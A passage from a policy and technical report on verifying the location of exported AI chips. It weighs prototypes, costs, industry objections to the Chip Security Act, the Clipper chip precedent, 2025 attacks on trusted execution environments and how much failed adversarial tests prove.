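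These two projects tested complementary parts of a check that doesn't depend on a secret key. Alpay and Alpay located a server, and Tee and Happel recognised individual chips. Neither group combined the two by timing a fingerprint from a known chip at a known distance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an older prototype that the Institute built with Mithril Security, a startup. The prototype is designed for an owner who leases a valuable AI model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The model runs inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment. The system is meant to keep the borrower from copying the model, report how much computing the borrower does, and let the owner switch the model off.

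The prototype is a working example of metering and an off-switch on hardware that an untrusted party holds, and the developers released the code so that others could repeat the work. However, it ran on Intel's general-purpose processors. The Future of Life Institute said it wasn't necessarily deployable as built, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The prototype shows that the functions can work together, but it is weak evidence that they would work on a cluster of AI chips, and it provides no evidence about location checks.

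### What it would cost

Supporters also argue that location checks are cheap enough to try. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run.

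Avellar and Grunewald now put the cost at under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer reports an IAPS projection of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which gives the same annual range. The newer estimate therefore assumes more servers and a much higher price for each. The H100 demonstration used Google Cloud Run, which suggests that verifiers could rent existing servers instead, and this might lower the cost.

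Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. The smuggling estimate for 2024 implies a value of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so $12.5 million equals the value of 250 to 350 of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled that year. This fits the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's reported finding that the ping-based option is the cheapest. These are projections, though, and the IAPS figures cover only firmware and landmarks. They leave out the staff who would follow up alarms, which could cost more if legitimately held chips often failed the check.

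### Catching ordinary smugglers

IAPS makes the most detailed argument for using a location check that some adversaries can beat. It divides adversaries by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. An American technology company greatly fears discovery and probably wouldn't try to cheat. A front company might try, but it would have to keep its false location plausible at every check, and one mistake could expose it. A hostile state may not care about discovery, but it would still have to pay to set up the deception and keep it running. IAPS concedes that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around the check. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful because it stops most low-effort attempts.

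The comparison with spam filters fits small resellers better than large operations. Spam filters face huge numbers of cheap attempts, while smuggling is more concentrated. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. At the values above, 10,000 chips are worth $360 million to $500 million, which leaves plenty of money for evasion. Users can also see the spam that gets through, whereas officials may never learn about a chip that got past them.

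A location check could catch many smugglers without having to detect false replies. Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't detect a diversion in transit. But a chip that goes straight from a Malaysian warehouse to China will never reply from a Malaysian data centre. If officials kept a register of exported chips and set a deadline for the first reply, a missing reply would alert them to a possible diversion, and they could send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar sequence, with timing checks first and video or site inspections where something looks wrong.

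This use depends heavily on completeness, meaning that honest chips reliably pass. Silence from a shipment is weak evidence of smuggling if a tenth of properly installed chips also fail to answer because of a firewall, a power cut or a slow connection. Testers can measure that failure rate with cooperative customers, without imagining every possible attack. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, recommended software-based location checks partly because they would provide data on how much smuggling there is and which exporters' chips are involved. Nvidia could start by publishing how many of the chips that Fleet Intelligence already covers fail to report on time, and how many of those are found on inspection to be where they should be.

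## The case that prototypes show too little

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have been asking for field data of this kind since 2025. On 21 July of that year, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, sent the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee the letter that the CAIS Action Fund calls circular. Without denying that prototypes exist, the associations argued that a demonstration in a closed, controlled setting provides little evidence about a worldwide deployment, and that Congress should strengthen export enforcement before it requires new technology.

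Their letter and later statements by critics together make four arguments: controlled tests don't carry over to tens of millions of chips, many data centres have no internet connection, nobody has tested the mechanisms against adversaries, and a mandatory mechanism would give attackers a new target. Answering each argument requires a different kind of evidence.

### Tens of millions of chips

The letter warns of having to track tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use, though it gives no source for the number. At that scale, even a 0.1% failure rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms per round of checks. Tests on a few dozen chips can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

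A larger trial could put a limit on the failure rate. If *n* cooperative chips all pass, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 passes would put it below 0.1%. This assumes that chips fail independently, but one firewall setting can block messages from every chip in a building, so testing 3,000 chips in one data centre would show little more about firewalls than testing one. A useful trial would cover many sites, with different networks and chip generations, and report failures for each site.

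This argument about reliability has weakened since Nvidia extended its own location software to more than 100,000 processors. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's chief executive, John Neuffer, still opposed "complex, costly, and unproven security features". The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill's cost to companies would fall below the threshold in federal law for expensive mandates on business.

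Some objections about scale are really about what a chip's location can reveal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, points out that a chip in a Singapore server might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The associations add that Chinese developers can use restricted chips remotely or by travelling abroad. No trial of a location check could answer these objections, because the check does not show who uses the chip. Congress is dealing with remote access separately. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which leaders have also cleared for the defence bill, contains provisions against remote access, and that the Commerce Department issued a first rule on it in November.

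### Data centres with no connection

A timing check needs a network connection, and the associations say that many data centres are *air-gapped*, meaning that their operators keep them off outside networks, usually for security. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the related point that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so if a chip doesn't respond, that doesn't show that anyone has diverted it.

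This objection was strong against the bill as introduced, which required location verification. The early text published by the House Select Committee on China defined a chip security mechanism only in general terms. A later draft from the House Rules Committee added on-site audits and company certifications as examples, and the CAIS Action Fund notes that air-gapped sites could use these instead of location verification.

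Huizenga's June text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published, also allows for chips that don't respond. Commerce could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but Commerce would have to consider how much time the companies reasonably need to verify or repair the mechanism.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Advance notice gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. Such an operator might also claim to be air-gapped to avoid the timing check, so Commerce would need a way to verify that claim.

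Commerce could measure the coverage problem by surveying how many licensed foreign sites lack a connection and recording how often chips at connected sites stop responding for innocent reasons. The associations give no figure for either. If 2% of exported chips were in air-gapped buildings, auditors could probably visit those buildings, but at 40% the timing check would leave most of the hard work to auditors.

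### Untested against adversaries

The associations also object that nobody has tested the proposed mechanisms in adversarial conditions. Of their arguments, only this one rests directly on the asymmetry between showing that a mechanism works and showing that it can be broken. No number of successful checks on cooperative customers would answer it, nor would a wider rollout of Nvidia's software.

The published prototypes support the critics here. Alpay and Alpay say their method is not tamper-proof, Tee and Happel say theirs still needs red-teaming, and the available accounts of the H100 prototype don't mention any attempt to deceive it.

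Critics are less persuasive about how a timing check would fail. CSIS says that adversaries could fool location checks with artificial delays, or with VPNs and proxies, which relay traffic through another place. Relays can mislead a check that relies on a machine's internet address. In a timing check, however, relays and delays only make a chip look farther from the landmark, and a smuggler needs it to look closer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy distinguishes between these methods, saying that attackers can easily spoof those that rely on a device's own report or on the layout of the network, while it criticizes timing as complex and often imprecise.

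CSIS raises a more serious problem, which is that the bill doesn't say how to verify a chip's location after someone has compromised its trusted execution environment. A signed reply might then come from something other than the chip.

Answering this argument would take attacks by capable testers who have the access and budget of a specified attacker. The associations want any solution to prove highly secure before Congress requires it, but they don't say against whom, so no result could meet their condition. They could fix this by naming an attacker and saying how long the check must withstand them.

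### The mechanism as a target

Critics also argue that the mechanism could harm the chips' legitimate users. TechNet says that security features without rigorous real-world testing may "expand attack surfaces", giving attackers more places to try to get in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says attackers might obtain location data from chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or use the mechanism to disable the chips. The Center worries most about a kill switch, because the Senate bill would have officials study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function.

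This security claim is about an outsider attacking an honest chip holder, whereas the argument about adversaries is about a holder deceiving the regulator. A mechanism could prevent one and not the other. For example, a location program might be impossible to deceive but contain a bug that lets an intruder into the server.

The critics have the logical advantage, because nobody can prove that a program has no exploitable bug. But they haven't demonstrated one, and their warning that the mechanism "may expand attack surfaces" applies to almost any new software. Comparing servers with and without the mechanism would provide more useful evidence. Independent reviewers could examine what the added code can access, who can send it messages, and whether an intruder who controlled it could reach the user's data or stop the chip. They could then try to break in through it.

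The Center assumes that chips sold in the United States would carry the same mechanism as exported ones. That depends on the design. A circuit built into every chip would be in both, but manufacturers could supply an optional program only to customers abroad. Audits and certifications add no code to the chip.

### What the Clipper chip shows

The Center's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) explains that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone scrambler, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Clipper as an alternative. Each chip encrypted a conversation and sent with it an encrypted copy of that conversation's key. Two government agencies each held half of what investigators needed to decrypt the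 key, and would release the halves for an authorised wiretap.

Matt Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related device that the NSA had given him. In 1994 he showed that users could keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from recovering their keys.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994) quotes Blaze's draft as saying that none of his methods let an attacker discover the contents of encrypted traffic. *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) reports him saying that the flaw did "quite the opposite" of helping people break into the system. Yet the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which most readers would take to mean that outsiders could listen in.

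Clipper's promoters had claimed that outsiders couldn't read users' conversations and that users couldn't shut out the government. Blaze refuted only the second claim. His result is therefore poor evidence that an oversight mechanism endangers its users. It is much better evidence for the argument about adversaries, because he defeated the mechanism with the device in his possession, as a smuggler would have it.

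Officials responded in 1994 much as supporters of location checks do now. NIST said government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this because it took substantial time and trouble. Blaze's own draft gave a time of 28 minutes, too long to wait when setting up a phone call. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without the feature. That was a reasonable defence of Clipper's security, but it also suggested that the scheme would miss the most careful criminals. A smuggler can't as easily buy an equivalent AI chip without the location check, so making evasion harder might achieve more for chips than it did for phones.

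The flaw probably played a modest part in Clipper's failure. Markoff reported that communications executives and privacy advocates had already widely criticised the scheme. Companies objected to its secret mathematics and feared that foreign customers would avoid equipment whose keys the US government held. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who had helped evaluate the technology for the government, said she didn't think the flaw undermined Clipper.

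Blaze wrote in 2011 that his paper "may have helped accelerate" the end of Clipper, but that the scheme would probably have failed anyway. The store of keys would have been a tempting target, and Clipper required costly hardware when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, and the government had to promise to buy a significant number of the phone devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Officials tried other versions of the idea for several years and gave up around the end of the 1990s. The flaw in Clipper can't explain why the later designs failed too. Blaze's account is one participant's recollection, but he had little reason to play down his own influence.

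Clipper therefore supports critics' argument about trust better than their argument about the power of a single attack. CSIS uses it this way, arguing that foreign firms won business by advertising products without US government access. It sees a similar risk for AI chips, and notes that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Neither a prototype nor an attack can show whether customers will switch suppliers, so evidence of that would come from buyers' decisions.

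### No data and no kill switch

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks are nothing like Clipper, which gave officials access to private conversations. A ping-based check reports a chip's approximate location and can't read the user's data or models, and the chip would keep working wherever it was. The Fund adds that the check needs only a software update, and that companies would run it openly and notify the government only about problems.

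This answers much of the argument about new targets. A program with no access to data and no power to stop the chip gives an intruder less to exploit than Clipper's key store did. But those limits describe how the program is meant to work, and attackers look for things it can do that its designers didn't intend. The location records would also need protection, even if they were accurate only to about 50 miles.

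The Fund overstates the Act's protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Foster is planning a licensing bill, so the Center's concern about future requirements is more than hypothetical.

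The reply does little to answer the other three arguments. A check that reads no data may still fail too often or be unable to reach an air-gapped site, and a chip's holder may still find a way to deceive it. Software does have the advantage that a manufacturer can update a faulty program. Markoff reported that a few simple changes could have corrected the Clipper chip's flaw, but the government would have had to start the design over.

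### A review by NIST

The associations asked for a NIST-led review of feasibility and technical standards, with help from industry and academia, instead of a mandate. TechNet calls this approach "Standards Before Statutes", and CSIS supports a NIST review partly to separate credible technology from startups' unproven claims. NIST could measure how often compliant chips fail, estimate how many sites have no connection, and inspect the added code for weaknesses.

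Whether the review also answers the argument about adversaries depends on who does the testing. NIST helped the NSA design Clipper, and according to NIST, government researchers knew about the weakness that Blaze later reported. The public learned of it from Blaze, an outsider who had a device to test and the NSA's permission to publish. A review of location checks could give several independent teams the same access and freedom to publish, and specify in advance which attacker they should imitate.

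## Which claims a successful attack refutes

Outsiders who get a device to test and permission to publish, as Blaze did, may still disagree with the manufacturer about what their attack refuted. The clearest recent example involves WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on trusted execution environments that university researchers published in autumn 2025. With physical access to servers and equipment costing about $1,000 or less, they obtained keys that processors use to sign attestations, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation.

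Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM applied to the company's third-generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail extended the work to newer generations.

TEE.fail compromised the security of Nvidia's GPUs by attacking the server processors they depend on. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that an H100 can offer confidential computing only alongside a server processor with its own trusted execution environment. A protected virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the server) runs on that processor and checks the GPU's attestation. An attacker who can forge the processor's signature can therefore pass off an unprotected machine as a protected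 one. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* attributes the Nvidia result to this dependence and doesn't mention anyone extracting a key from a GPU.

### The vendors' replies

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in a 2021 paper. It said the encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and does not stop them from altering data or replaying old data. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks" are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its trusted execution environment. Arm, whose processor designs many other companies use, gave a similar answer about Battering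 RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Intel also said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's StackWarp flaw, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, did get a CVE, and exploiting it requires only privileged control of the server's software. An overseer who judged Intel's processors by their CVEs could therefore miss the attacks that matter most when the adversary has physical possession of the machine.

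SecurityWeek mentions notices from Intel and AMD but none from Nvidia. Nertney's 2023 paper, which Nvidia published, puts "basic" physical attacks in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope.

### The cloud customer and the overseer

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) rejected the vendors' defence. He agreed that the attacks need physical access, but said "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." ("Secure enclave" means a trusted execution environment.) A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious code on the same system and proof of what is running. He added that resisting every physical threat would take the anti-tamper hardware of specialised security modules.

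Which of them is right depends on the user. Suppose a hospital rents cloud servers to analyse patient records. It trusts the data centre's locks and guards, but worries about other customers and about hackers who take over the cloud company's software. The 2025 attacks don't give those adversaries a way in, so the hospital's protection may still hold. It fails if the hospital also distrusts the technicians who can open the server.

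Now suppose a regulator wants the same type of server to report on a company suspected of exceeding a limit on AI training. The company owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any machine. Physical attacks, which the hospital could reasonably ignore, are now among the most important.

The oversight claim says that the mechanism withstands every attack the chip's holder can carry out. The vendor's promise supports that claim only for the attacks the vendor promises to resist. If the holder can carry out the 2025 attacks and the vendor never promised to resist them, they refute the oversight claim but not the vendor's. In that case, the vendor's promise gave no reason, even before the attacks, to believe that the mechanism would withstand them.

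Intel advises anyone relying on its attestations to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. These certificates could help the hospital avoid a server in an unknown building. They help the regulator much less, because they would confirm that the machine belongs to the company under investigation. The regulator could have a neutral operator house the servers, which would shrink *H*, but the claim would then depend on that operator's guards. Neutral hosting would not help with smuggled chips.

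Mior, an attack that The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported in November 2026, refutes a vendor's own claim. It lets a malicious host fake the signed report of what a protected virtual machine runs. The attacker needs control of the server's start-up software and of its hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. In its original description of SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treated both as "fully untrusted", so Mior belongs to *V* as well as *H*. It is a problem for both the hospital and the regulator, and AMD is issuing fixes. Another 2026 attack, DDRop, requires brief physical access and affects both Intel and AMD, so it raises the same dispute about scope as the 2025 attacks.

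### What happens to each oversight claim

The table shows how the 2025 results affect four claims about oversight when the adversary has the machine.

| Claim | Effect of the 2025 results |
|---|---|
| A signed report proves which chip answered | Refuted for the affected Intel processors, weakened for Nvidia's GPUs |
| A signed report proves what the chip runs | Refuted for the affected Intel and AMD processors, and for Nvidia GPUs that depend on them |
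| Delay caps distance | Untouched |
| A licence check cannot be removed | Weakened if the check runs in an affected trusted execution environment, otherwise untouched |

For affected Intel processors, a valid signature no longer identifies which chip answered, because anyone with a copied key can sign as that chip. The 2025 results also show that secrets in widely used commercial hardware can leak to whoever has the machine, though they don't show that anyone can extract the separate keys in Nvidia's GPUs. Because Nvidia excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, an overseer still has little assurance that a GPU's key is safe.

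The attacks most weaken claims about what the chip runs. Such claims depend on a genuine key and a protected environment, and the attacks compromised both. The Hacker News reports that on AMD systems, Battering RAM could insert a backdoor into a protected virtual machine without raising suspicion. If a developer's own server reports how much computation a training run used, a valid signature alone no longer lets an auditor rule out a false report. This matters more for the usage reports that O'Gara and colleagues discuss than for location checks, which only have to establish which chip replied.

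*Delay caps distance.* A reply's delay still limits how far away the responder can be, because a stolen key cannot make signals travel faster than light. But a decoy with a copied key could answer in the chip's place. The 2025 results therefore cast doubt only on the identity half of the check, which Tee and Happel's fingerprints are meant to replace.

*A licence check cannot be removed.* None of the three attacks targeted a licence check, and the on-chip versions that Ansari reviews had no working prototype. If the issuer keeps the signing key and the chip needs only the public one, copying the chip's key would not by itself let the holder forge a licence. The holder might instead tamper with the program that checks the licence. On Intel systems, Battering RAM could write data into protected programs, so a licence check running inside one would be at risk.

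The nearest working example is a prototype by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, which put a usage meter and an off-switch inside Intel SGX. Nobody has reported using the 2025 attacks on it. But if it ran on an affected processor, the model's owner could no longer rely on SGX to stop a borrower with physical access from interfering with them. A licence check built into a chip's circuits would need separate tests.

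### Narrowing a claim after a break

A vendor may respond to a successful attack by calling it "out of scope," so readers have to check whether the vendor's earlier documents excluded it. If they did, buyers could decide in advance whether they needed protection from it. If the vendor excluded the attack only after someone carried it out, the original claim has failed and the vendor has replaced it with a weaker one.

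The earlier document should date from before the vendor learned of the attack, which may be months before the public did. The Battering RAM team, for example, told the vendors earlier in 2025. The 2021 paper that Intel refers to would easily meet this test, but Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) posted what appears to be the same paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, on 10 July 2025. That date alone would not show that the paper came first, because Intel may already have known about Battering RAM by then.

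There is also a technical reason to think Intel's narrower promise came first. An article quoted in the comments on Schneier's post explains that early trusted execution environments encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, which allowed stronger encryption. Server chips often have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger encryption would slow them down too much.

The earlier wording must also cover the attack. AMD's replies cite a table in its 2020 paper. That paper excludes "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", which alter a running machine's memory, and Battering RAM is such an attack. But AMD's notice says TEE.fail compromised the *confidentiality* of data, and the 2020 paper does not clearly exclude physical attacks that only read memory. It even says SEV-SNP can block certain physical attacks on memory chips. AMD's statement that "physical vector attacks" are out of scope is therefore broader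 than the paper it cites. AMD had excluded attacks like Battering RAM beforehand, but it seems to have at least partly widened the exclusion after TEE.fail.

AMD's reason for excluding these attacks is also less convincing now. In 2020 it called them "very complex" and said they required significant access and resources. Even if that is no longer true, AMD never promised to stop them. But an overseer who accepted the exclusion because smugglers seemed unlikely to manage such attacks now needs a better reason to accept it.

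Nvidia's scope is harder to pin down because "basic" and "sophisticated" are vague, and a company could call any attack sophisticated once it has succeeded. But Nertney's example of a basic physical attack covers the type of equipment that the TEE.fail team used, and one stated goal is that such attacks "cannot leak data or code". On a natural reading, TEE.fail defeated that goal. Nvidia could answer that this was a goal in an early-access paper, and that the paper leaves the server's main memory to the processor makers. But Nvidia's goal depended on that memory being protected from such attacks, and Intel and AMD say they never promised this.

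Outsiders may struggle to notice such gaps. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from what it called "fragmented and incomplete" information.

Buyers may also hear broader promises than the technical documents make. In a technical paper first issued in November 2025 and revised in April, Intel (2026) lists full protection of memory against software attacks, but only partial protection or none against physical ones. In its annual security report, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. Resellers can add to the confusion. *Threat Model*, documentation from the confidential cloud software company enclaive, assumes that attackers can physically probe a server's connections and presents SGX as a defence. That may have been accurate for early versions of SGX, but a regulator who relied on it for the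 affected servers would be counting on protection that Intel does not promise.

Vendors sometimes release updates against attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD said in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) that a different physical attack fell outside its threat model, but that it had provided updates anyway as an extra layer of defence. The updates make that attack harder, but AMD still doesn't promise that its chips will resist physical attacks. An overseer could require such updates, but would still need separate evidence that the chips can withstand attacks by whoever holds them.

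## How much it means when testers fail to break a mechanism

An overseer could test the mechanism by hiring a capable team to attack the chips. If the team fails, either the mechanism is strong or the team missed a flaw, so the overseer needs to know how much more to trust the mechanism after that result.

### The rule of three

The limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate of cooperative chips comes from the rule of three, a standard method for trials that produce no failures. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *q* of failing. The probability that none fails is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

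> (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can rule out a death rate above about 6%, but not one of 3%.

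The exact formula is better for small samples. Alpay and Alpay's check rejected all 11 decoy sites in the B200 test. If those sites were a random sample of the false locations a cloud provider might claim, the formula gives an upper bound of 24% on the share of such claims the check would accept.

An adversary will choose the attack it expects to work best. Of the ten decoys that Alpay and Alpay list for the Sofia test, only Reykjavik passed. That is a failure rate of 10% averaged over the list, but a provider in Sofia who knew about the weakness would claim to be in Reykjavik and pass every time. More random trials would give a better estimate of the average, but the adversary's chance of success depends on the worst case. NIST similarly notes, about attacks on AI models, that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target.

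Testers don't need to sample locations if the only question is where the reply came from. The nearest probe in the B200 test ruled out everywhere more than 79 kilometres away, including places that nobody had chosen as decoys, which is much stronger evidence than 11 rejections. But this doesn't show that the right machine replied. Nobody can list every way of faking that, so testers have to search for attacks and may miss some.

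Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the trial included and for how long, and how thorough its methods of detection were. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients, but thoroughness usually matters more in security tests.

### Updating on a failed attack

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference thoroughness makes. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the mechanism is secure against the attacker in the threat model. Let *d* be the probability that the testers would find a flaw if there were one. If the mechanism is secure, the testers are certain to fail. If it isn't, they fail with probability 1 − *d*. After a failed attack, the probability that the mechanism is secure is therefore:

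> *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The table gives the result for three starting points.

| Probability before the test | After failure, *d* = 0.1 | After failure, *d* = 0.5 | After failure, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| 70% | 72% | 82% | 96% |

Testers' failure to break a mechanism is weak evidence that it is secure if they were unlikely to find a flaw. If they had only a 10% chance of finding any flaw that existed, their failure raises the probability that the mechanism has no flaw from 30% to 32%. If they had a 90% chance, it raises that probability from 30% to 81%.

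The starting probability matters too, and people may disagree about it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and argues that analysts should use all the information they have, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions. For a new oversight mechanism, that includes the record of similar ones. If the mechanism depends on the server processors that the 2025 attacks compromised, and the adversary has physical access, 30% is probably too high. Someone who starts at 5% should still think the mechanism is probably insecure after it passes a test with *d* = 0.9.

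Several tests are better than one if the testers work in different ways. If three independent teams, each with *d* = 0.5, all failed, the probability that the mechanism has no flaw would rise from 30% to 77%. But teams often share training and tools, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a flaw, if there is one, is of a kind no team would look for. Their combined *d* then can't exceed 0.6, and the probability can't rise above 52%, however many teams take part.

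### What makes an adversarial test informative

A report that testers found nothing is hard to interpret without information about *d*. Readers need to know what the testers could do, how long they had, what access and information they received, what they stood to gain, and who controlled publication.

How much a failed attack means depends most obviously on the testers' skill and time. A team of software specialists is unlikely to find a flaw that requires laboratory equipment, and a team with one chip may avoid any attack that could destroy it. A smuggler with hundreds of chips and a year to spend could get the equipment and risk destroying some of the chips.

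Giving testers the documentation and source code can partly make up for a shortage of time. They can begin attacking at once, whereas an outsider may spend months working out how the system fits together. Real attackers may start without these materials, but they can study a chip they hold for years, and employees can leak the design.

The access testers get should also match a particular claim. MITRE's *Attack Phase Flags and Scenarios*, part of the rules for a hardware-security contest, sets out five attack scenarios inside a fictional chip company. The attackers play a technician bribed by a rival, and the rules specify which devices the technician can reach and which passwords they lack. If nobody succeeds in a scenario, observers know which security requirement held and what access the attackers had.

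Security firms can provide the same information in ordinary commercial work. In 2026 Cure53, a German testing company, examined a system that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology uses to protect research data. The testers reported that they had remote access and a private channel to the developers, so readers can judge that the test was better suited to finding software flaws than to showing what someone could do by opening the server.

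Rewards affect how hard testers look for flaws and what they do with the ones they find. A $50,000 bounty may attract good researchers, but a reliable way to defeat a location check could be worth far more to someone smuggling 10,000 chips. When testers could sell a flaw to a smuggler, their contracts and professional reputations may affect whether they report it more than the size of the bounty does.

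Independence and freedom to publish determine whether outsiders learn what the testers found. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding any flaw, but its sponsor would suppress half of such findings. For outsiders, who see only what is published, *d* is 0.45. If no flaw is published, their probability that the mechanism has none rises from 30% to 44%. It would rise to 81% if the sponsor suppressed nothing.

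Organisers can also measure *d* by planting flaws. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes Hack@DAC, a contest whose organisers added security features to two chip designs, stated the security objectives and the attacker's abilities, and inserted bugs for teams to find. If testers found eight of ten planted flaws, a reasonable estimate of *d* for similar flaws would be about 0.8. The estimate could be too high for real flaws, because organisers can plant only the kinds they already know about.

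Planted flaws also avoid part of Herley's objection that nobody can observe that a system is secure. His objection makes *p* impossible to check, because checking it would take a collection of systems known to be secure. But *d* is how often testers succeed against insecure systems, and organisers can build those on purpose.

Any estimate of *d* will go out of date as attackers improve. In July 2026, SETH Lab at Texas A&M University held the *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, a contest on whether AI agents can break the security of chip designs before manufacture. If such agents make skilled attacks cheaper, a chip that survived human testers in 2024 would need another test.

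### DARPA's bug bounty

In 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a large public trial of experimental processors designed to stop malicious software from exploiting weaknesses in hardware. Five teams from universities, industry and a research institute had built the processors. DARPA gave outside researchers three months to attack them and offered cash for successful attacks.

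DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours testing the SSITH hardware defenses. They found ten flaws across all the designs, seven critical and three of high severity. The designers fixed four during the trial and the testers confirmed the fixes, though DARPA's website for the programme gives the number as three.

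The testers put in about six and a half years of full-time work in total, which is a lot for a public test, but an average of 22 hours per researcher is not much time to learn an unfamiliar processor. A government agency with seven engineers could match the total in a year and let them specialise in one design.

The trial supports DARPA's conclusion that the processors were quite effective against common software-based attacks. The designers deliberately ran vulnerable programs on their processors, so an attacker had a known way in if the hardware protection failed. Most of the flaws that researchers reported came from a separate challenge to write any program that could break the designers' security claims. Most of the critical flaws involved interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system, which suggests that testing each part separately would have missed some of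 them.

Researchers found no flaw in one processor, Morpheus, which keeps re-encrypting information that attackers need. The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) announced that the "unhackable" chip had "lived up to its name". But Todd Austin, who led the design team, said "I think it is hackable" in IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers*, though he thought hacking it would be very hard.

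IEEE Spectrum also overstated the test by crediting 580 researchers and 13,000 hours to Morpheus alone, when those are DARPA's totals for every design tested. The University of Michigan says only that Morpheus was the second most popular of seven targets. An equal share, one-seventh of the hours, would have been about 1,900.

Even 580 independent failed attempts on Morpheus would leave considerable doubt. By the rule of three, as many as 0.5% of similar researchers might succeed. At that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of another 200 researchers would break it. One success would be enough, because other people could reuse the attack.

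A more basic limit for chip oversight is that the trial did not test physical attacks. The researchers worked over the internet on processors that DARPA had emulated on reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud. They could not open a machine or tamper with a finished chip, so *d* was zero for physical attacks. The result is some evidence that Morpheus would resist a remote intruder, but not that it would resist a smuggler with physical access to it.

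### Proofs and their assumptions

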